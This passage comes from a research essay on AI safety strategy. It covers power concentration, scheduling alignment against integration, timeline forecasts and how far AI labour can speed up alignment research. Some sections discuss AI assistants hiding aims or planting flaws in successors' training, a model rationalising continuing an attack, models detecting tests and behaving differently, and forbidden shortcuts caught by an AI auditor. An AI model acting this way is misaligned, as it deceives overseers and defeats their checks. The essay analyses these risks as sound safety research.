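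The post also warns that whoever controls AI that outperforms people at most work could gain economic, military and political dominance, and that governments might be unable to enforce rules against them. Making the models public might not help much, because whoever had the most computing power could then dominate. People whose labour was no longer needed would also have less leverage to demand a share of the wealth. The commenter would rather trust one winner than many owners of superhuman AI, since any one of those owners could cause a catastrophe if bent on revenge.

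Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) examines this last danger. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, both because such systems seem easier to build than ones with good values of their own and because people who run AI projects like power. The first owners could try to stop anyone else from building AGI, but this might require sabotage and constant surveillance, and could start a nuclear war. If they don't try, more people will obtain AGI that can improve itself. Eventually one of these people may tell their AGI to hide, grow stronger and attack.

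Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by betraying the others, although all would be better off if nobody did. When the same parties meet repeatedly, fear of retaliation can keep them cooperating. But Herd thinks the first attacker would probably win outright, so nobody could retaliate. Decent owners would also be slower to risk mass destruction, which would give the worst owners an advantage.

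The risk of an attack rises with the number of owners. If, for illustration, each had an independent 1% chance of ordering an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 5% with five owners and about 63% with 100. A balance that holds among a few governments could therefore fail as AGI spreads.

One commenter argued that if the first attack wins, a responsible owner could also act first and stop anyone else from building AGI, so this can't be as difficult as Herd suggests. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, and that responsible people may be unwilling to attempt it. This reply is reasonable, but Herd's scenario still depends on attack being much easier than defence. If aligned AI made defence easier, having several owners would be less dangerous.

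Herd acknowledges that countries have so far survived a similar standoff over nuclear weapons, though with only nine nuclear powers. After the discussion, Herd concluded that a handful of government-controlled systems might coexist for a time, but not indefinitely unless AI found new ways for their owners to cooperate. Herd's remaining hope is that the first owners will recognise the danger, agree to halt further AGI development and share the benefits widely. This hope relies partly on early governance work, because Herd thinks early political pressure would make this more likely.

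### If alignment fails, or help comes early

Critics of MacAskill and Moorhouse object that nobody has shown that people can align superintelligence at all, and that if they can't, preparing for life after alignment is a distraction from preventing a takeover. How people should divide their effort therefore depends on how likely they think a takeover is. Someone who puts the chance at 90% expects the problems of a world still under human control to matter in only 10% of futures, while someone who puts it at 10% expects them to matter in 90%. All else being equal, the first person should value work on those problems one-ninth as much as the second.

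The objection applies less to work on dangers that come before superintelligence. People could use weaker AI to seize a government whether or not anyone later solves alignment. Some governance work also helps with alignment. For example, an agreement between rival countries to share power could reduce the pressure to race and leave more time for alignment research.

Defenders of deferral can argue instead that aligned AI will arrive early enough to help with most of the list. *alignment is not all you need* replies that AI may not be good enough to solve these problems until it is capable enough to cause them. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, because AI improves faster at some tasks than at others. For example, AI helped find the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis while people still did most other work. It could likewise become very good at forecasting a policy's effects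 or finding terms two governments would accept, well before it could take over the economy.

Early help from AI may be least reliable on ethics. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* argues that philosophy is exceptionally hard to train AI to do, because people don't know how to judge philosophical answers. The essay therefore predicts that AI will become good at AI research before philosophy, and that an intelligence explosion will begin before AI has answered the necessary ethical questions.

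Early AI help could still mean that people don't need to do many research tasks now. It would help less with tasks that depend on timing or consent. For example, a very capable AI adviser could explain to the winner of a race why agreeing to share would have been a good deal before the outcome was known, but the winner would still have little selfish reason to share.

### A test for whether a problem can wait

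The philosopher Toby Ord has made the more general point that some work to reduce existential risk is most valuable early, while other work is more valuable later. To decide which applies, people can divide a problem into tasks and ask four questions about each one:

1. Could serious and lasting harm occur before the people who need AI help have it?
2. Does the task depend on something that will disappear, such as uncertainty about who will win?
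3. Once help arrives, will there still be time for the steps that AI can't speed up?
4. Will the people who control the AI want the task done, and will its advice be honest?

A task can wait if the answers are no, no, yes and yes. Any other answer is a reason to start now. To illustrate the third question, suppose that useful AI help is three years away, the deadline is in five years, and a treaty needs four years of negotiation and approval that AI can't shorten. Waiting for help would mean finishing two years late, so negotiations would have to start within a year.

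The table applies the test to some of the examples above.

| Task | Can it wait? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for drugs by hand | Yes, if AI is about to transform the search | AI will soon do the same work much better |
| Expanding capacity for drug trials | No | Trials will still take time after AI finds the drugs |
| Preventing a seizure of power | No | AI of intermediate capability may be enough to carry it out |
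| Agreeing to share power after a race | No | The winner will have little reason to agree |
| Planning how to settle other star systems | Yes, if an early agreement delays settlement | Superintelligence could help with the planning |

People will often be unsure whether a problem can wait for aligned AI. Starting too early may only waste some effort, whereas waiting too long could make the problem impossible to fix. But a bad early decision can also have lasting effects. Forethought notes that in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. When people have to make an agreement before they understand what it is worth, they can limit what it commits them to or set a date to review it. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for instance, provided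 for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

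## When a sequence runs out of time

A plan to finish alignment before starting on integration needs enough time for both. Some steps in each problem can't start until others have finished, so each problem needs a certain amount of calendar time, called its serial time, however many people work on it. Starting on both problems at once can save time but requires some rework.

### The scheduling conditions

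Let A be the serial time of alignment and I the serial time of integration. Let R be the time that rework adds to integration if people start integration early, and let D be the deadline, which for now is the same for both problems. All four are in years, counted from today.

- **In sequence**, integration starts after A years and ends after A + I. The plan works if A + I ≤ D.
- **In parallel**, both start today. Alignment ends after A years and integration after I + R. The plan works if A ≤ D and I + R ≤ D.

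Suppose alignment takes A years, integration takes I years, and redoing integration work that started too early takes R years. Integration ends after A + I years if it waits for alignment, and after I + R years if it starts now. Starting early therefore brings the end forward only if R is less than A. If redoing the work would take longer than waiting, it is better to wait.

With the invented values A = 4, I = 5 and R = 2, the sequence takes nine years and the parallel plan takes seven.

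| Deadline | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Works | Works |
| 8 years | One year late | Works |
| 6 years | Three years late | One year late |

The choice between the plans decides the outcome only if the deadline is at least seven years away but less than nine. In general, when R is less than A, the width of this window is the smaller of I and A − R. Either plan would finish in time for someone who expects the deadline in 20 years, but someone who expects it in three needs to shorten the work, perhaps with AI labour, or delay the deadline, perhaps with a pause.

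The conditions assume that different people work on each problem. If regulators keep asking alignment researchers for advice, or both groups compete for the same money, parallel work will lengthen A. In the example, alignment could take up to three years longer than planned and still finish no later than integration.

A sequential plan can work if alignment and integration have different deadlines. Suppose alignment has to be ready within six years. If integration has the same deadline, neither the sequential nor the parallel plan works, but if society has nine years to adapt, the sequential plan finishes just in time. An earlier deadline for integration favors the parallel plan. If alignment can take ten years but integration has to be ready in seven, the sequential plan finishes two years late and the parallel plan finishes just in time.

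Integration also involves several tasks, and some, such as agreements to share power, have much earlier deadlines than others. Planners therefore need to apply the conditions to each task separately, and may find that the sequence works for only some of them.

### Research that more people can't speed up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has used a toy model to show why serial time matters so much for alignment. In the model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 fall into four strands of 25 years each. Different people can work on the strands at the same time, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

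Forty people could do all of this in 25 years, with four working on the long strands and the other 36 completing five short pieces each. Hiring another 4,000 people would not get it done any sooner.

Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away, so researchers have one year to spare. If somebody's work brings AGI forward by two years, researchers have only 24 years for strands that need 25, and they fail even if that work also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible research. Soares was answering people who defend research that advances both capability and alignment on the grounds that it helps alignment more. In the model, such research uses up irreplaceable calendar time to make progress that the field could have made by hiring more people.

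The model leaves even less time for integration. With A = 25 and D = 26, a plan that put alignment first would leave society one year to adapt.

The numbers are invented, so the argument depends on whether alignment contains such long strands of work. Soares thinks many people can divide up the work of observing how AI models behave, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds may take a few people many years. He argues that technical fields often develop around slightly wrong ideas, until a new generation learns enough from the old framework to see the problem clearly and is young enough to find another approach. If alignment needs three rounds of this, those rounds are unlikely to fit into five years, however important the field has become by then.

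This is also a reply to the case for putting capability first. Supporters of that approach expect alignment to attract far more talent and money once dangerous systems exist. Soares has doubts about this, but argues that even if it happened, the field would then have plenty of researchers and very few years left.

Critics on LessWrong responded that theory is more serial than most human activities, and that engineering can speed up enormously when a country assigns many more people to it, as in wartime. One reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody does, many engineers could help.

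In the discussion under *PSA*, a 2026 post on how few people work directly on aligning superintelligence, one participant argues that nearly every major science grew by trial and error and that deep theory came later. The people who built the first experimental nuclear piles, for example, understood chain reactions only in general terms and had to measure much of what they needed to know. Another participant gives general relativity as a counterexample. Einstein proposed its starting principle in 1907 and published the finished equations in 1915, before most of the experimental confirmation.

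Einstein's eight years are much shorter than the strands in Soares's model, but would still be too long if powerful AI were two or three years away. Researchers could avoid the wait by using trial and error, but not on systems that could resist correction.

### Whether alignment researchers stack

Serial work would be less of an obstacle if several leading researchers could share it, but Soares doubts that they can. In his terms, researchers "stack" if a team four times as large finishes the job in about a quarter of the time. He thinks the people capable of leading alignment research don't stack, because each new one pursues a different direction. Assistants and good support might double one leader's speed, but a second leader adds almost nothing to the first one's project. Soares says he has tried several ways to get such people to work together, and none succeeded.

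He illustrates the problem with another toy model, in which every direction leads to a solution after exactly 30 years. Adding directions doesn't help, because the first solution still arrives 30 years after the first person started.

A commenter pointed out that this result depends on every direction taking the same time. Suppose instead that each has the same chance of success every year and takes 30 years on average. With ten independent directions, the first success comes after an average of three years, which is as fast as if all ten leaders had stacked perfectly. Another commenter replied that any direction probably needs some minimum time before it can pay off. If that minimum is ten years, followed by a random wait that averages 20, the average time to the first success is:

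- one direction: 10 + 20 = 30 years
- ten directions: 10 + 20/10 = 12 years
- a hundred directions: 10 + 20/100 = 10.2 years

The first few extra directions shorten the search a great deal, but after that almost all the remaining time is the minimum, which more directions can't reduce. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every direction eventually works. Several commenters thought most would fail, which would make trying many of them more important but would also lengthen the search.

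Paul Christiano, whom Soares names as one of the researchers who don't stack, was more optimistic about the field in Wiblin and Harris's 2019 interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*. He didn't discuss stacking directly, but he said that two groups at OpenAI, where he then worked, had begun to run similar experiments, though one had started from AI systems that debate each other and the other from breaking hard questions into easier ones. He also saw a smaller gap than before between long-term safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. He wanted more people working on theory, engineering and experiments with human reasoning, though he said alignment was still far from a normal academic field.

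Christiano also disagreed about how much lost time matters. When Wiblin asked whether it would be good to speed up all AI research by 20%, safety and capability alike, Christiano answered that it didn't matter much for alignment, because it would mostly make everything happen sooner. He thought having twice as many people working on AI would be a good trade if half of them really cared about the long term, though he accepted that this would leave less time to think about alignment.

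In Soares's model, if a 20% speed-up applies to everything, AGI arrives after 21.7 years instead of 26, but the long strands take 20.8 years instead of 25, so researchers still finish in time. If the speed-up comes from hiring, AGI arrives after 21.7 years but the strands still take 25, so researchers finish too late. Christiano's answer is right if faster AI research also means faster thinking about alignment, and Soares's is right if it only means more people.

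Both were mostly giving impressions of a small field, which has since grown. One participant in the discussion of *PSA* counts a few hundred people doing direct alignment work, most of it incremental. Different researchers' contributions to much of this work do seem to add up. Järviniemi and colleagues, for instance, could divide their study of eight models among several people, and other researchers can build on the results. Soares's worry applies better to theory, where far fewer people work.

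A larger field may also make stacking easier. In *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a LessWrong discussion, Nathan Helm-Burger estimates from experience in academia that the odds of two competent researchers seeing a new problem similarly and working well together are between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. A group of ten people contains only 45 possible pairs, so it probably has no such match. A group of 300 has 44,850 pairs, which at the same odds would include about 45 to 224 matches, though those people would still have to find each other.

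Others in the discussion suggest ways to help someone whose work nobody can share, such as paying for tutors in unfamiliar mathematics or taking over their chores. This help would shorten the serial work a little, but the person would still have to do the thinking.

### What rework looks like in practice

The value of R matters as much as the values of A and I. Manufacturers have dealt with the same problem for decades. A carmaker can start building the tools for a part before designers finish drawing the part, but if the drawing changes, the toolmakers may have to start again.

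In 1997 the management researchers Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney published *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, which traces the harm from starting a later stage early to how slowly the earlier stage settles the facts it needs and how much later work a change in those facts would spoil. When changes spoil little, people can start with rough information and update it. When changes spoil a lot but the facts settle quickly, it is better to finalize them early. The hard case is when the facts settle slowly and changes spoil a lot. People can then look for the facts that will settle first and start only the work that depends on those.

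Terwiesch and Loch tested a similar idea in 1999 on 140 completed projects in the electronics industry. They found that overlapping the stages saved time only when teams could resolve uncertainty early.

Some integration work is easier to do before alignment is solved than other work. A government that hires technical staff will probably find them useful whatever alignment researchers discover. But if it writes a detailed safety test for superintelligence into law, it may have to replace the test when researchers learn how such systems fail.

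By the same reasoning, it may be best to start integration partway through alignment research. In the example with A = 4, I = 5 and R = 2, integration takes seven years if it starts today. Suppose the first year of alignment research settles the most important facts and cuts the rework to half a year. If integration starts after that year, it ends 1 + 5 + 0.5 = 6.5 years from now, sooner than under either original plan. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if it saves more than a year of rework.

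Companies normally wait for trial results before they pay for mass production of a vaccine. In 2020, several companies in the US government's Operation Warp Speed deliberately started large-scale manufacturing of Covid-19 vaccines while trials were still running, according to a 2021 report by the US Government Accountability Office. The US regulator authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, and hospitals began vaccinating people three days later.

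If a vaccine failed its trial, the company would have to throw away the doses it had made. This would waste a lot of money but hardly delay anyone else, so R was small when measured in time. The government reduced the risk further by backing several vaccines that worked in different ways. This helped in December 2020, when Sanofi and GSK announced that their vaccine had produced too weak a response in older adults. They had to improve the formula and repeat an earlier stage of testing, but by then other vaccines were ready.

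Even with the early start on production, companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, about a third of what they had agreed to supply to the United States by the end of March.

Working in parallel probably suited vaccines better than it will suit AI. The large trials tested whether a finished recipe worked, and if it did, manufacturers could use the doses they had already made. Alignment research may change what lawmakers need to regulate, so more of their early work could be wasted. A law or treaty is also harder to discard than a batch of vaccine, because the people who benefit from it will defend it.

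### Where timelines stood in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined it as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model completes half of the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself may take much more or much less time to do them.

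In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year, compared with the threefold increase implied by METR's earlier estimate of seven months per doubling.

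These figures cover tasks whose answers people can check. Models do worse when success depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that writes code well but chooses research directions badly will speed up capability and alignment work by different amounts, which affects the schedule.

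The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its members' forecasts have moved a great deal in one year:

- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same leap would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July they thought the pace was closer to 75%.
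- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company that had such a system would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with this system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029.

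METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the November change, though EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

Other forecasts give longer timelines. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* gave a median of three years until AGI and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using much of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by reward). METR's November figures don't yet show such a slowdown. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, whose answers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Those answers are now three years old, and a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060.

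Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the short forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. Naam compared extrapolations from METR's measurements with OpenAI's and Google's reports on AI use in their own research. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. We should expect some gap because real research is messier than a benchmark, but this one is large enough to cast doubt on any forecast that treats a time horizon as a measure of useful work.

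### Why a faster trend doesn't fix the deadline

Forecasters must choose which task length matters before they can turn METR's trend into a date. The table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 27 hours to each of three possible thresholds if it kept doubling at a steady rate.

| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---:|---:|
| One working month (167 hours) | 9 months | 18 months |
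| One working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 43 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 34 months | 67 months |

A faster trend brings every date closer, but the dates still differ by more than two years. Nobody knows which threshold is right. In April, Kokotajlo gave an earlier date partly because he had decided that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three. At the current rate, this change alone moves the date about six months earlier. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They had also started to use other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

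They also note strong disagreement about the shape of the curve. The dates in the table are too late, perhaps by a lot, if each doubling comes faster than the last, and too early if companies run short of money or computing power for training.

Measurement errors have a fairly small effect on the forecasts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current rate, an error of that size moves a forecast by only about four months. Naam's 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, or 18 months. The delay could be much longer, because Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing more slowly than the extrapolations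 predicted.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that AI capability has no scale with equal units. One degree Celsius is the same increase at any temperature, but one more point on a benchmark can mean a tiny gain in ability or an enormous one. Lewis argues that people can still use benchmarks to tell which of two models is better, but not how much better it is or whether progress is speeding up. This probably goes too far for time horizons, since an hour of human work means something outside the test. But two tasks that each take a person a year can require very different abilities, so a one-year horizon on software tasks doesn't show that a model could do a year of alignment research.

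Even an accurate date for the arrival of superhuman AI researchers would not tell us the deadline for solving alignment problems. The two dates could be close together or far apart. Christiano suggested in the 2019 interview that the gap depends partly on what drives progress. If AI improves mainly through more computing power, which takes time to build, people may have longer between noticing serious alignment problems and having to solve them. If clever ideas are enough, AI that automates research could leave them little time.

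A faster trend should still change people's plans, because it makes early deadlines more likely. In the earlier example, the sequence needs nine years and the parallel plan needs seven. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between five and 11 years from now, the sequence has a one in three chance of finishing in time, and the parallel plan has a two in three chance. If new evidence moves the whole range two years earlier, and AI doesn't also shorten the work, the parallel plan's chance falls to one in three and the sequence has no chance.

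## Whether AI labour can shorten the remaining work

All of these schedules assume that people do the work at roughly today's speed. Someone who favours solving the problems in order could reply that AI will do most of the later work, and do it fast enough to finish both alignment and integration before the deadline. This depends on how far people can trust what the AI produces and how much of the work it can speed up. The same AI also speeds up capability research, which brings the deadline closer.

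### Using AI to align more capable AI

OpenAI made the best-known attempt at this. In July 2023 it set up a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, and hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and the team broke up, but other developers could follow the same basic plan:

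1. People align a model that is good enough to help with research but too weak to do serious damage if they have made a mistake.
2. They run many copies of it on alignment research, for example to look for flaws in training methods.
3. They check the results and use the ones that hold up to align a somewhat stronger model.
4. The stronger model becomes the new assistant, and the cycle repeats.

If the plan works, people have to align only the first assistant unaided.

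One objection to using AI to help make AI trustworthy is that it is circular. People want the help because they don't know how to make AI trustworthy, but they can rely on it only if the assistant is trustworthy already. An assistant with hidden aims could leave a flaw in the training method for its successor, which might then share those aims. Even an assistant without such aims could mislead people. In July 2026, Mythos 5 found convenient but invalid reasons to continue its attack, and an assistant with the same habit might find similar reasons to call a training method safe.

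Errors can also build up from one model to the next. If each handover had an independent 95% chance of passing on good alignment, ten in a row would all succeed only about 60% of the time.

Supporters of the plan can answer that people often check work without trusting whoever did it. Independent programs checked every line of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so people could accept it without trusting Claude. People can also rerun an experiment or test a piece of code. But there is no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean for the hardest questions in alignment, such as whether a training method will still work on a system clever enough to fake good behaviour.

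Researchers can also start with systems too weak to plan a deception. OpenAI's team tried a small version of this in 2023, when it used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the training of the much stronger GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed about as well as GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which was much better than its supervisor but worse than when it was trained on correct answers. The experiment is only weak evidence about models that have an incentive to mislead their supervisors, because GPT-4 had none.

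Both answers are convincing for the first few rounds, when the assistants are weak and people can follow their work. In later rounds people either check more slowly or check less, and slow checking limits how much time the plan can save.

### How much a partial speed-up saves

Suppose a project takes S years and AI makes a share f of it run k times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The new length is:

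S(1 − f + f/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If AI speeds up 80% of a five-year project tenfold, then S = 5, f = 0.8 and k = 10. The other 20% still takes 5 × 0.2 = 1 year. The accelerated part shrinks from four years to 0.4, so the whole project takes 1.4 years. No value of k can bring the total below one year, because AI doesn't speed up the other 20%.

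| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 3.75 years | 2.75 years | 2.53 years | 2.5 years |
| 80% | 3 years | 1.4 years | 1.04 years | 1 year |
| 95% | 2.63 years | 0.73 years | 0.30 years | 0.25 years |

Once AI is ten times faster at 80% of the work, speeding up that 80% even more saves less than five months. Extending the tenfold speed-up to 95% of the work saves about eight months.

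In 2025 Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve made a key part of the software for the company's Gemini models 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only about 1%, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Those figures imply that that part had taken up only about 5% of the training time.

The share of alignment research that AI does little to speed up probably includes long training runs and the time people need to understand and check results. Nobody knows how large that share is, and it may shrink as AI learns to do more. AI could cut five years of work to a few months, but only if it speeds up almost everything.

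### When more copies stop helping

The easiest way to raise k is to run more copies of the AI. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, models why this may stop working. The model starts from a difference between goods and ideas: two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm are worth little more than one. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results.

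In standard economic models of research, returns can diminish, so doubling the number of researchers need not double progress. But with enough researchers, progress in these models can still be arbitrarily fast. Trammell objects that no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

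In Trammell's model, useful research effort therefore equals the smaller of two quantities. One is the raw supply of researchers and equipment. The other is the amount that existing methods can put to work at once, which depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology. If those methods can keep 10,000 copies of an AI usefully busy, the next 10,000 add nothing. Once AI does all the research, there are three cases:

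- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the limit doesn't bind, and an intelligence explosion can happen as standard models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology that the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

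Trammell doesn't claim to know which case is right, and says people have barely studied the question. One proposed experiment would give the same problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time, to find the group size at which they mostly repeat each other's work. Copies of an AI may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. Trammell expects this to allow a large jump in how many can work together, but the jump might happen only once.

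AI could also speed up research without adding researchers. For instance, each AI copy could develop better judgement much faster than people do. Developers could also make the copies, which are now very alike, think more differently. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded on 2 July 2026, Ord told Wiblin that AI self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion and might not work at all, though he finds an explosion credible enough to take seriously. He also thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

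The following month, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) showed mathematically why the most extreme kind of explosion, in which capability grows towards infinity as a fixed date approaches, is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. It can happen only if the time for one round of self-improvement falls rapidly towards zero. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of rounds fit into two years. But if every round takes at least three months, because people or AI systems have to train and test a new model, at most four fit into a year. Capability could still grow faster than exponentially, since each round could bring a bigger gain than the last, but it would not become infinite by a fixed date.

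Any such limits would slow both AI-assisted alignment research and the capability research that sets the deadline. AI would be less able to make up for delays in alignment work, but the deadline would also be less likely to suddenly move much closer.

### How well AI chooses experiments

Better judgement is the most important way around Trammell's limit, and Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of that judgement in *TasteVal*. They gave AI models eight research problems, in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist harmful prompts. The model being tested described an experiment in words instead of writing code. A second model, the same one in every run, carried out the experiment and reported the results, so a model could not win just by being a better programmer. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, an AI chip.

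Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each problem. Models are scored on how much chip time they need to match the best expert's result, so a model that needs 20 hours when the expert needed 40 scores 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

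The experiments run one after another, so a high score means less waiting as well as less work. If the slow year in the earlier example consisted entirely of experiments like these, a researcher who chose them 2.3 times as efficiently would finish in about five months. The one-year limit holds only while AI can't speed up the slow part, and TasteVal is some evidence that AI is starting to do so.

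Other results are less impressive. If we compare only the quality of the models' final answers and ignore how much chip time they used, the improvement has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, without accelerating. Models have become much quicker at reaching expert results, but progress beyond them is slower. The models also made some basic mistakes. The best human experts measured how much results varied by chance before they believed a small improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

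None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and none of the human experts' submissions did either. The test may be too short for anyone to invent much, so it can't settle whether AI could supply the new concepts that Soares thinks alignment needs. It also doesn't test the ability to choose which problems are worth working on.

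The study also used an AI auditor, built on Opus 5.5, to search every run, including Opus 5.5's own, for forbidden shortcuts. People confirmed the violations it flagged, which catches false alarms but not violations the auditor missed. The stakes were low in this study, but a laboratory that used AI to check its alignment research would face the same problem.

### What Google DeepMind has reported

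An AI that chooses experiments well may still do little to speed up a whole laboratory. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers think AI's growing role in research will soon lead to full automation and rapid progress, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing tools.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) supports the second group. In October 2026 it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the research with people still involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, and that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet around 88% of changes still needed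 repeated guidance or contributions from people.

These findings are compatible because coding is only one part of research. The 88% is a share of code changes, not of time, so it does not measure the slow share in the formula. For example, a person might spend two minutes guiding a change that would once have taken a day.

On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview with DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, that seems to contradict the October report. According to The News International, Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. But Faisal points out that "recursive self-improvement" was the newspaper's summary and that the interview included no figure for the effect. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances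 in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control some of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models, but Kavukcuoglu says the laboratory is still far from a cycle that runs without people.

Both accounts could be true. Three of the four models came out after Argon, so the pace may have changed, and AI could contribute a lot to a model without making the whole laboratory much faster. Still, the October finding deserves more weight until Google publishes numbers, because Kavukcuoglu has to persuade investors that nearly $205 billion of spending this year is worthwhile. The October finding may not apply to other companies, since METR found signs of acceleration at Anthropic.

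### Whether alignment gains as much as capability

AI labour helps with solving the problems in sequence only if it speeds up alignment and integration by more than it brings the deadline forward. There is reason to expect capability research to gain more, because it often has a clear measure of success, such as a test score, and AI can try one change after another until the score improves. Alignment researchers can score how often a model misbehaves in a test, but a model can earn a good score by detecting the test and behaving differently during it.

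Jaffe and Sherburn's study gives a rough idea of how much a clear measure helps. For four of the problems, they hid the scoring method, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, chance could explain these drops. The human experts had known the scoring method, which puts the models at a slight disadvantage in the comparison.

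If the effect is real, it may delay AI's help with alignment more than prevent it. Hiding the score reduced both models' performance by a similar proportion, so it didn't clearly slow the improvement from one model to the next. If scores double every three months, halving a model's score puts it about three months behind. That is usually a short delay, but it could matter a lot during an intelligence explosion.

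*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs on alignment and other AI safety research, and compared their choices with the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. So a model that could do a great deal of research work was still poor at judging which safety research was worth doing. The test measures judgement rather than speed, and the human figure shows that experts also often disagree with each other.

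Better tests like the one in *TASTE* could help developers train AI to do alignment research. But one of the test's creators admits in the paper's LessWrong discussion that capability research also depends on judgements that are hard to check. Techniques that improve an AI's judgement about safety proposals may also improve its judgement about capability proposals.

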